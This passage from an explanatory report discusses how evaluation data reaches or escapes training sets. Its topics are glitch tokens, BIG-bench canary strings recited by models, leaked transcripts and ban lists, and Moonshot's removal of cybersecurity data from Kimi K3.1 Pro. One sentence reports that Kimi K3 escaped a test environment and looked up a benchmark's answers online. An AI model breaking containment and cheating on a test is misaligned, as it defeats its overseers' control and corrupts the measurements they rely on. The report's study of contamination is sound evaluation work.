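By this definition, an average of 14.88% of tokens were glitch tokens. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 17.17%, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. Models often struggle to spell words they know well, so the spelling and counting tests probably account for much of the difference. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence about filtering.

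Tang and colleagues also showed that a model can know about a subject even when it mishandles the token for it. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when a space split the name into ordinary tokens. The researchers fixed 85% of glitch tokens by replacing each with other tokens that spell the same string. A glitch is therefore evidence about the training of one token, not about everything the model learned about the subject.

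### Canary strings

Canary strings are more deliberate markers. In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, included one, a hexadecimal code, in its files so that developers could filter them out. Other benchmarks later adopted longer codes that contained the original, so that a filter for the BIG-bench code would catch their files too.

According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an AI safety forum, at least five released models have reproduced the canary code: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If a model recites the code when it cannot search the web and the code is not in its prompt, that is very strong evidence that the code was in its training data. A random code of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model cannot work it out from general knowledge.

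However, a model may have learned the code without training on BIG-bench itself. Blog posts about AI evaluation also include the code, sometimes without any test questions. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears in more copies, so dozens of these posts could be enough.

The simplest explanation is that the developer ignores the canary string. According to the post, Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings. It searches for the benchmark questions instead. In a reply below the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it also finds questions copied without the string, though they would prefer to use both methods. The post's author considers it weaker because it cannot find benchmarks that Google did not think to include. Gemini's ability to recite the canary string therefore does not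 mean that Google's filter failed.

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements often suggest that it filters on canary strings. The post offers no explanation. Some pages may have contained altered copies of the string, for example with a line break in the middle. An exact search would miss these, and the mosaic memory experiments showed that models can memorize a passage from altered copies. Anthropic may also have applied the filter to only some of its data. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

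A model that can't recite BIG-bench's canary string may still have trained on the benchmark's questions. If somebody copies a question into a forum without the string, a filter that looks only for the string keeps the page. A model could train on many such pages and never learn the string.

### Transcripts, logs and lists of banned words

People often separate a text from its label when they publish records of how a model handled it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives the example of a blog post about a benchmark, which may include a model's reasoning on some of the questions. It also imagines ornithologists discussing the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. N-gram decontamination can find either page if the page quotes the question, but probably not if it gives only the reasoning and the answer.

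Chat records can have the same effect. If a user pastes a document into a chatbot and the conversation later appears online, the document has a new web address that a site blocklist doesn't cover. Researchers also publish transcripts of AI systems behaving badly in safety tests, and these transcripts resemble the stories that Tice and colleagues added to their training data.

Land and Bartolo found signs that writing about language models puts text into training data that would not otherwise be there. Many vocabularies contain special tokens that should never occur in ordinary text, such as one that hides a word the model has to guess. Some of these tokens appeared to be trained anyway, probably because programming guides and code repositories print them as normal text, which some tokenizers convert into the special tokens.

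A list of banned words can put those words back into training data. Finke found that the models more often recognised Chinese spam phrases that had more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.45). Some of the results were spam, but others were lists of phrases for content moderators to block. The correlation doesn't prove that the models learned the phrases from GitHub, since phrases that are common there may be common elsewhere too.

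A model with internet access can also retrieve excluded text during a task. Constantin (2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If somebody published the log of such a run, a later crawl could collect both the answers and the example of cheating.

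### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and reported how removing cybersecurity data had affected it. Comparisons of a leading model with and without filtering are rare. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company increased post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept general programming tasks.

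Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. When Moonshot compared the two K3.1 Pro versions, each had three attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data included | 90.5% |
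| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that advance the frontier of hacking ability. By Moonshot's own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model.

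The 9.5-point difference comes close to measuring counterfactual influence, but Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as text, so the result does not show how much the text alone contributed.

Training on ordinary programming tasks could explain the remaining 81%, even if no security text leaked through the filter. These tasks teach a model to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do, write a program, run it and correct the errors, which are the skills it needs to exploit a flaw. Similarly, Ruis and colleagues found that models solving reasoning problems draw on documents about a method and don't need documents that contain the answer.

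K3's lower score supports this explanation. K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and kept most of its improvement without the security data. But K3 may already have learned a lot about security in pretraining, and better post-training may have improved K3.1 Pro's use of that knowledge. Maier mentions removing data from midtraining and reinforcement learning, but not from K3's original pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security text, such as descriptions of bug fixes in ordinary code repositories.

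Outsiders can investigate further because Moonshot has published the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). As with the biology models, they could test for arbitrary details that cannot be deduced, such as the names attackers gave their files. They could also measure how much fine-tuning on security text it takes to raise the score from 81% to 90%. A quick rise would be ambiguous, though, because a model that is good at programming but had no security training might learn just as fast.
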